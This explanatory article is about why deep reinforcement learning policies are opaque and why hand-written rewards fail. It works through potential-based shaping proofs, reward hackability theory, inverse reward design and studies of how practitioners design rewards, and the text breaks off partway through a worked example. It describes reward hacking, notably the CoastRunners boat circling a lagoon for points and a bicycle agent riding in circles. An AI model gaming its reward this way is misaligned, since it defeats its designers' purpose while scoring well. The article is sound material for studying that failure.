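# Why deep reinforcement learning policies are hard to interpret and their rewards hard to design by hand

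## How a deep reinforcement learning agent is trained and why it is hard to read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used the method to master Go and Atari games, control robots, and propose treatments for sepsis and diabetes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) also lists uses in communication networks and in language models that reason through problems. In all these uses, people have trouble understanding what the trained network does and writing a scoring rule under which a high score means success.

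OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

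An agent's reward is the number it receives after each step, and the reward function is the formula or program that produces that number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network. Training found a policy for the boat that earned a great deal of reward, so the fault lay in the reward function. Reward misdesign means writing a reward whose best policy is not the behaviour the designer wanted. Reward hacking occurs when the agent scores highly on its reward while failing the purpose behind that reward. A separate task metric, such as the share of races finished, would have exposed the failure at once, but anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the boat was an excellent racer. OpenAI's explanation was that people often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do, so they fall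 back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

### States, rewards, returns and values

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, divide the process into discrete time steps. At step t the agent finds the environment in a state, sₜ, and takes an action, aₜ. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s) = Pr(aₜ = a | sₜ = s)

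The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward,

rₜ₊₁ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where R is the reward function, and the cycle starts again. The record of one run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, is a trajectory. Strictly speaking a state is a complete description of the environment, and many agents see less than that. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, gives the pixel values of an image as an example of what an agent may have to work from.

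Training aims at more than the next reward. It maximises the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a boat has three steps left. It can head for the finish and earn 0, 0 and 10, or circle for targets and earn 3, 3 and 3. With γ = 0.9 the two returns are

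finish: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.10

circle: 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 = 8.13

and circling wins by a hair. Without discounting, finishing wins by 10 to 9. The same rewards therefore favour opposite behaviour depending on γ, a setting that designers adopt partly for mathematical convenience, since it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

A value is a return that one can expect. The state value V is the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on, and the action value Q is the expected return if it first takes a particular action and then follows its policy:

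V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action does than the policy's average. If the boat in the example chooses between its two courses by tossing a coin, V is 8.115, circling has an advantage of 0.015, and finishing has an advantage of −0.015.

A sparse reward is given only on success, such as when the boat crosses the finish line. It fits the goal closely, but the agent learns slowly because it begins by steering at random and may never reach the line to receive a reward. Even a simple sparse reward can fail to capture what the designer wants. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot receives +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, and it shows no improvement. With no discount and no penalty for time, it receives the same total reward for escaping after ten thousand steps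 as after ten. The common remedy is a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze.

A dense reward also gives the agent reward for steps that the designer expects to lead to success. Adding such rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. The risk, as in CoastRunners, is that the agent may pursue these rewards instead of the goal. In Sutton and Barto's example, an agent rewarded for capturing chess pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. DeepMind (2020) classes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling in the lagoon.

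### How training changes the network

A policy network contains adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes in a loop. The agent runs its current policy and records trajectories. The training algorithm estimates which recorded actions led to more return than expected, then shifts the weights to make those actions more likely in those states and the others less likely. The agent then runs the updated policy, and the process repeats.

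Sutton and Barto show the principle on a single choice that the agent makes over and over. Each action has a preference, H, and a higher preference means a higher probability. After each try the preference for the chosen action changes by

α × (reward − average reward) × (1 − π(a))

where α is a small step size, and the preferences for the other actions move the opposite way. Take the coin-tossing boat again, treat the return of each course as its reward, and set α at 0.1. If the boat circles, it earns 0.015 more than average, and the preference for circling rises by 0.1 × 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.00075. If it heads for the finish, it earns 0.015 less than average, and the preference for finishing falls by the same amount while that for circling rises. Whichever course the boat tries, the update pushes it towards the lagoon. The push is tiny, but training repeats it a great many times.

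With a network, the algorithm applies the same idea to every weight at once:

θ ← θ + α × A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the set of all the weights, A is the estimated advantage, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make action a more probable in state s. Other algorithms estimate the values of actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes one of these, Q-learning, which corrects its estimate of Q after each step by comparing it with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. The Deep Q-Network, an early success on Atari games, stores these estimates in a neural network.

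The quantities in these updates are states, actions, rewards and weights. No term in them favours a policy whose steps a person could name, such as "approach the target, wait, turn", over a tangled one with the same return. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary machine learning can include such a term. The algorithm minimises its error plus a penalty for models that are hard to interpret, and it may also face a hard constraint on the form of the model. Standard deep reinforcement learning has neither the penalty nor the constraint.

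Even a small policy network can contain thousands of weights. OpenAI's tutorial builds one with two hidden layers of 64 units each. A network of that shape for Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, takes in four measurements, outputs two action scores, and has 4,610 weights. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a small decision tree that does the same job using tests on values such as the pole's angle and the speed of its tip. A plot of the tree's decisions shows that its policy does not treat left and right alike. Checking the network for the same asymmetry would require feeding it mirrored situations and comparing the outputs.

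### Where the opacity comes from

Some of the difficulty is common to all neural networks, whose internal units do not correspond one to one with concepts. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a concept, such as a target about to reappear, may be distributed across many units. Rudin and colleagues list separating these features, known as disentanglement, among the open challenges for interpretable machine learning in general, including image classifiers.

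Raw inputs such as pixels also make a policy harder to interpret. A tree that tests the pole's angle is easy to follow because the angle means something by itself, whereas a single pixel does not. Rudin and colleagues doubt that anyone would find an image classifier interpretable merely because it used only a few pixels. Similarly, a short rule about the brightness of one pixel would explain very little about an agent that plays from the screen. This problem, too, applies to any network that works on images, and some agents don't have it. A robot controller that takes in joint angles, for example, at least starts from quantities with names.

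Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because an agent's action makes sense only in light of what follows, whereas one can judge an image classifier's answer immediately. Steering away from the finish line looks like a mistake until the targets reappear. In a study that Sutton and Barto recount, Reddy and colleagues trained simulated gliders to climb on rising air. The gliders gained more altitude as the researchers raised the discount rate, up to a best setting of 0.99. At that setting, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. To explain one banking turn fully, one would have to account for a hundred or more steps of turbulent air and the glider's own later choices.

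The agent also produces its own training data. In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with the right answers attached, the examples exist before training starts, and people can inspect them. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, as Liu points out in the course notes *RL Basics*, so the data change whenever the policy changes. The feedback often indicates only whether things went well, not which action was correct. Once a boat has settled in the lagoon, it gathers no more experience of the rest of the course, and what its network would do there probably depends on what it retains from early training.

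Writing the policy as a decision tree over named quantities removes the distributed features and the pixels, but this solves only part of the problem. The rule "push left when the pole leans left" does not show why the push helps two hundred steps later. Rudin and colleagues leave open whether anyone can design interpretable models whose explanations capture such consequences. They conclude that interpretability is generally harder to achieve in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, which follows from how reinforcement learning works. They also call deep network policies essentially impossible to understand. That is a 2021 expert opinion unsupported by measurement, and it may be too strong, since they also cite work that found hierarchical structure in the last layer of a game-playing network.

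### Tuning a reward by watching the agent

An unreadable policy makes the reward harder to write. Sutton and Barto say that designers often search for a reward by informal trial and error, and most practitioners surveyed since then work this way. The designer writes a reward function, trains an agent and watches it. If the agent fails to learn, learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, the designer edits the reward and trains again.

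In this loop, the designer has little to judge by except the agent's behaviour. A high return doesn't show that the reward function is right, because the return is calculated from it; the circling boat had a very high return. The weights don't help either, for the reasons above. The designer has to compare what the agent does with what they intended, and Sutton and Barto note that these intentions are the same criteria the designer is trying to translate into the reward. The designer also sees only the situations that come up, and in those they can't tell whether a policy does the right thing for a good reason or a bad one.

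The loop may still be needed even if designers think more carefully at the start. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding what the agent should achieve, not how it should achieve it. But they also report computational experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto in which intuition alone was not always enough to devise a good reward, and small details of the reward could affect performance. Because agents have limited computing power, information and time to learn, a reward that differs from the designer's goal can bring the agent closer to that goal than rewarding the goal itself would. Sutton and Barto compare this to taste. Animals cannot measure nutrition, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which mostly leads them to nutritious food.

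Rewarding anything other than the true goal risks another failure like the one in the lagoon, but an agent rewarded only for the true goal may never start learning. Sutton and Barto prefer to put hints in the initial guess at the value function, which can guide early learning without changing the reward. They add that this does not always speed learning up.

### What a person may want to read

People who ask to understand an agent can mean its reward, its policy or the reason for one action. Rudin and colleagues sketch an agent that manages type 1 diabetes. Its state is the patient's data, including diet, exercise and weight; its action is an amount of insulin; its reward is positive when blood sugar is within a healthy range and negative otherwise. Any doctor could understand that reward, but could not learn from it which doses the agent gives, or whether the agent would accept one episode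 of severely low blood sugar in exchange for many hours in the healthy range. Answering those questions requires the policy, which is the whole mapping from patient data to dose. A regulator who worries about patients unlike those in the trials needs the policy most. A patient who asks why tonight's dose is so high wants the reason for one action.

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they try to explain: the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. The reward function has no separate category. Saulières also distinguishes readable policies from post-hoc explanations. A readable policy has a form that a person can follow, such as a small decision tree or a short program. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a trained network's decisions. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced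 a decision.

A post-hoc explanation is separate from the network it describes, so it can be wrong in a way that a readable policy cannot. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the decision. Rudin and colleagues argue from experience with supervised learning that post-hoc explanations are often incorrect or incomplete. Readable policies can perform less well, however. Rudin and colleagues cite a method for writing policies as programs that performed slightly worse than the networks it was meant to explain.

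Distillation trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to copy a network's decisions. The tree can replace the network as a readable policy, in which case its rules are the reasons for each dose. If the network still chooses the doses, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and its value depends on how faithfully it reflects the network.

Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on these problems. Proofs show what must be true of whole classes of reward functions or networks, given certain assumptions. Surveys and recorded design sessions show how people write rewards. Tests under changed conditions can reveal differences between policies that looked the same in training. Other researchers examine the networks' internal workings, compare their benchmark performance with that of readable policies, or measure whether explanations help readers. Developers' reports, like the one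 on the boat, show that a failure happened but not how common it is.

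## What can be proved about reward functions and about explaining networks

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The trouble in CoastRunners came from rewards for intermediate steps, and a designer can avoid that kind of trouble by restricting the form such rewards take. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential, Φ, which is a number the designer assigns to each state according to how promising it seems. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

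F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. Ng and his co-authors proved that it never changes which policies are optimal.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its negative term cancels the positive term of the first. The cancelling continues down the line, so after n steps the only terms left are

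γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero because γⁿ does. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which makes the first term zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The same calculation applies from any later state s, so shaping lowers V(s) and every action's Q(s, a) by Φ(s). It therefore changes neither the ranking of the actions nor their advantages.

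Suppose an agent lives on three squares in a row: far, near and goal. It starts on the far square, earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and has γ = 0.9. A designer in a hurry adds a progress bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. The agent can now go straight to the goal or shuttle between the far and near squares for ever:

straight: 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.80

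shuttling: 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Now let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that Φ is −2, −1 and 0. A step from far to near adds 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, a step back adds 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, and the step into the goal adds 1:

straight: 1.1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.90

shuttling: (1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.81) = 2.00

Without any bonus, going straight returns 0.90 and the alternative returns 0. Shaping raises both returns by exactly 2, which is −Φ of the far square, so going straight still returns 0.90 more.

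Progress bonuses have failed in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In one attempt, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 proof. Ng and colleagues trace such well-known "bugs" to shaping rewards that do not come from a potential. They also proved the converse of their result, that any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term, multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

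None of this guarantees fast learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential as its first estimate of Q. Shaping is therefore equivalent to putting a hint in the initial value function, where Sutton and Barto prefer to put hints, and a poor hint takes time to unlearn. Even adding 2 to the potentials of the far and near squares, which leaves the best policy unchanged, reduces the total reward for stepping into the goal from 2 to 0, so the agent's first success looks unremarkable. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* mentions earlier work in which a simulated two-legged walker learned faster with such shaping, though the gain depended heavily on the quality of the reference motions on which the potential was based.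 Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treats invariance (keeping the best policy) and informativeness (speeding up learning) as separate aims.

The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, which deep reinforcement learning often fails to reach. Two networks, one trained with shaping and one without, may settle on different suboptimal policies without contradicting the theorem.

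### When a proxy reward can be hacked

Potential-based shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies. Most written rewards have no such pedigree. They are proxies, which leave out or simplify parts of what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

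J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans some combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room has a true value of 1, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be either unhackable or hackable. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value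 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen.

These proxies are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can act randomly, the proxy that omits the kitchen is no longer safe. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse robot ranks higher on the proxy. A policy network that outputs probabilities can represent both behaviors.

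Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. Let N(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy can expect to take action a in state s. Its expected return is then

J = Σ R(s, a) × N(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. This is linear in N. One can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction; a policy ranks higher the further it lies in that direction. Take two rewards that point in different directions. Some small move goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. If the set of policies has any volume, a policy somewhere inside it can make that move and still be in the set, and the policies at the two ends of the move form a hackable pair. Only rewards that rank all policies identically escape, along with trivial rewards that give every policy the same return.

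The theorem still applies if we exclude bad policies that a competent algorithm would not settle on, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best has volume. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, any reward has a non-trivial, unhackable alternative that ranks them differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one straight line. On a line, a non-trivial reward can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse, so two such rewards cannot partly disagree. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan inside a learned simulation of their environment, where the harmful errors are in the simulation rather than the reward. Exploitation of these errors is again essentially unavoidable on large policy sets, and there is no general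 guarantee against it even on finite sets.

The definition counts every misranked pair, however unlikely training is to find it and however small the loss. It is also symmetric, so a dishwashing reward is hackable just because some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues concede that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find such a policy, and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". In experiments by Pan and colleagues that they cite, training on hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

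Laidlaw and colleagues have since proposed a less strict definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts a proxy as hackable only if the proxy's best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This seems closer to what designers fear. Misranking two hopeless policies no longer counts as hacking, but the boat in the lagoon still would if the reference policy finished races. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing a policy trained on a learned reward before deployment.

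### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A true reward function may not exist, although the discussion so far has assumed one. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, and Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on what came before. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

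One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going right, up or down, but no mixture is. No Markov reward makes exactly those four policies best. A smaller case shows why. Imagine an agent that alternates between two states whatever it does, and a designer who wants it to choose a different action in each. The return is the sum of a part f earned in the first state and a part g earned in the second. For both acceptable policies to be best,

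f(1) + g(2) = f(2) + g(1) = the maximum

The two unwanted policies have returns f(1) + g(1) and f(2) + g(2). These returns add up to twice the maximum, and neither can exceed the maximum, so both equal it. Any reward that makes the wanted policies optimal therefore makes the unwanted ones optimal too.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) considered preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express these preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard conditions for representing preferences by expected utility. The fifth requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, so a shared first step may weaken a preference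 but not reverse it. The same-direction task violates this axiom because the designer prefers another step left after a step left, but another step right after a step right.

Without the fifth axiom, a reward function still exists, but it may depend on the entire history. In practice, a designer can often add the relevant part of that history to the state. For example, if the agent observes its own last move, the designer can penalize it for changing direction. Abel and colleagues' result therefore depends partly on what the designer has left out of the state, and it does not show that reinforcement learning can never teach such a task.

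The counterexamples from Abel and colleagues also don't show how often a task has no suitable reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that they give no necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to be expressible. Abel and colleagues did sample random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. But real tasks usually have more structure than random sets of policies.

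Abel and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes the visit counts of each one and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then solves a linear program for rewards that make the acceptable policies score higher than the others. The team tested such a reward on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35 per cent of moves slipped sideways. With this reward, Q-learning found one of the two very cautious policies that the designer wanted. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that differed slightly from both.

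The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. With four states and three actions, there are only 81 deterministic policies to consider. Nobody could write such a list for an Atari game, and having one would leave the agent little to learn. The description of the environment matters too, because Abel and colleagues proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may therefore have no correct reward to write.

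### What an agent's behaviour reveals about its reward

A designer could observe optimal behaviour completely and still not know which reward function produced it. On the three squares above, an agent heads straight for the goal if the reward there is 1, if it is 100, if every step gives a reward of −1, or if the designer adds any potential-based bonus. A reward of zero everywhere also makes that policy optimal, along with every other policy.

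*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the work of Ng and colleagues by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. The paper explains that whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on how the reward will be used. It is harmless for an agent that will only ever repeat the same task in the same environment, but it matters once the environment changes, because two rewards with the same optimal policy in one environment can have different optimal policies in another. Behaviour recorded across several tasks narrows down the possible rewards.

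When an agent does well, the designer has confirmed only that its reward function is one of many that fit this behaviour, and these may differ in situations the agent has not yet encountered. When an agent does badly, the reward may be wrong or training may have stopped too early, and the designer may not be able to tell which from the behaviour alone.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes use of this ambiguity. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then meets lava, which she never thought about. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive into the lava. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she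 had in mind when she wrote it.

The reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain that it crosses. Let w be the weights Alice intends, v the weights she writes and M the training environment. An agent that plans with v in M produces certain average feature counts, φ(v). Alice's true satisfaction with the result is w · φ(v), which means each intended weight times the matching count, summed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a reward the better it serves her in training:

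P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ(v))

A high β describes a careful designer and β = 0 one who writes rewards at random. For this expression to be a probability, one must divide it by its total over all the rewards she might have written,

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ(v′)) dv′

and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention after seeing v:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the robot's prior belief.

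The lava result follows from these lines. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ(v) is zero for every reward v Alice could have written. The intended weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). Although the robot learns a lot about grass from reading the reward, its belief about lava doesn't change if the prior on that weight is independent of the other weights.

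A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and a short cut across one square of lava is worth 2 more than the detour, apart from the lava itself. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior. The short cut is then worth 2 − 10 = −8 compared with the detour, so the robot takes the detour. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason.

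The experiments used simulated grids. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and test maps had 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method touched lava in a much smaller share of runs than robots that took the reward literally, including when the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and had no feature for lava. Results were worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for the target before the method was applied. In another version, two sensors agreed in training but disagreed on lava, just as points and winning might diverge in a racing game, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

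These experiments all used small worlds, linear rewards and simulated designers. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times, and it needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Its main assumption is that the written reward works well in training, so it can't correct some of the failures that designers would most like to fix. For example, the boat in CoastRunners went in circles on the same course where it trained. Given that boat's reward, inverse reward design would treat the circling as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method protects against problems in situations the designer did not foresee, but it relies on the designer to notice problems in the foreseen ones.

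### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Reading the policy itself would help with the ambiguity, because a person could then check what the agent would do in places it has not been. Complexity theory gives one measure of how hard that is. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision. The models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For example, such a model could take 30 yes-or-no facts about a diabetic patient and decide whether to raise the insulin dose.

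They studied linear models, multilayer networks and free binary decision diagrams, a class that contains decision trees but also lets branches rejoin. A linear model compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
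| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows moderately with model size. For the other entries, computer scientists know of no method that avoids extremely rapid growth in the worst case, and most believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, rather than only deciding whether one exists, as in NP-complete problems.

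We can find the smallest change to an input that reverses a decision tree's answer by counting, for each leaf with the opposite answer, the tests on its path that the input fails, and taking the lowest count. For a linear model, we flip the inputs that move the sum furthest towards the threshold until it crosses. Multilayer networks have no such procedure because their units can represent any logical formula, and asking whether the output can change may amount to asking whether that formula has a solution. Trying every combination of 30 binary inputs takes about a billion evaluations, and each additional input doubles that number.

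In the table, how hard a model is to explain depends on the question as well as the type of model. Counting is as hard for linear models as for networks, since it resembles counting the combinations of unequal weights that exceed a limit. Finding a smallest sufficient set of inputs is hard for decision diagrams but easy for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also proved, with a finer measure of difficulty, that some questions are harder for deeper networks than for shallow ones. Later researchers have applied this kind of analysis to other models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) cites studies of nearest-neighbour classifiers and ensembles, and one by Bassan and colleagues on neural networks within reactive systems.

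These worst-case results show that no fast method can answer such a question for every network, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. They don't show whether a given trained network is one of the hard cases. The Cart-Pole network, for example, takes in only four measurements. If each is rounded to 100 levels, there are 100 million combinations, which a computer can check one by one. A network that plays from pixels has far too many possible inputs for this, but training may have left regularities in it that make many questions easier to answer than in the worst case.

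The questions also concern one decision at a time. A smallest set of facts that determines tonight's insulin dose does not explain what the dose is meant to achieve by morning. Computing an answer is also different from understanding a model. A decision tree with a million branches counts as easy under the measure used by Barceló and colleagues, though nobody could read it. They do not claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability.

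## How practitioners design rewards by hand, and what it costs

Most people who design rewards do it by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) asked researchers how they had arrived at the rewards in their published papers. Researchers explained the process for eight papers, and for all eight they had tuned a weighted sum of terms by trial and error.

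These answers show how common the practice is but not how good the resulting rewards are. To find out, Booth and colleagues gave people a task with a known right answer and watched them work.

### One-hour design sessions

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it counts as fed only if it ate on the previous step. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is fed.

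A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

Participants could have used the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], as their reward, and every available algorithm could have learned from it. Instead, 97 per cent of the 30 participants shaped their rewards.

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They had to train at least three agents, and the ten whose agents performed best would earn a bonus of $10. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

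Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly from the rules of the grid, so that poor training could not explain a bad result. They compared the number of fed steps each policy achieved with the number achieved by the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. By this test, 53 per cent of participants had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

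Some participants may never have seen their reward fail. The food and water moved to random corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and a third of possible placements put them in opposite corners. Someone who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never getting that layout.

The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, and anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. An hour is also short when a single deep reinforcement learning agent takes 3 to 11 minutes to train on this grid. Experienced engineers with more time would probably do better on the same task. But their own tasks rarely involve setting only four numbers, and Booth and colleagues made this one easier than they had first intended. After watching the first 12 participants struggle,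 they shrank the grid from six squares a side to four. Eight of those 12 submitted an invalid reward, as did eight of the 18 who worked on the smaller grid.

### Ranking states instead of summing rewards

The transcripts suggest why so many rewards failed. One participant, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is the best state, so it gets 1, and that being hungry and thirsty is the worst, so it gets −1. P25 also thought it better to have quenched thirst than sated hunger, and submitted

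[−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]

This is a reasonable ranking of states, since the agent can't eat until it has drunk. But training maximises the sum of rewards over time, so the agent may collect more reward by staying in a middling state forever than by travelling to an excellent one.

Put the food and water in opposite corners of the smaller grid, where they can be nine steps apart. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry but not thirsty, so it averages 0.3 per step. An agent that fetches food goes through a cycle:

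walk to the food: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7

eat until thirsty: 10 × 1.0 = 10.0

walk back thirsty: 9 × (−1.0) = −9.0

average: 3.7 / 28 = 0.13

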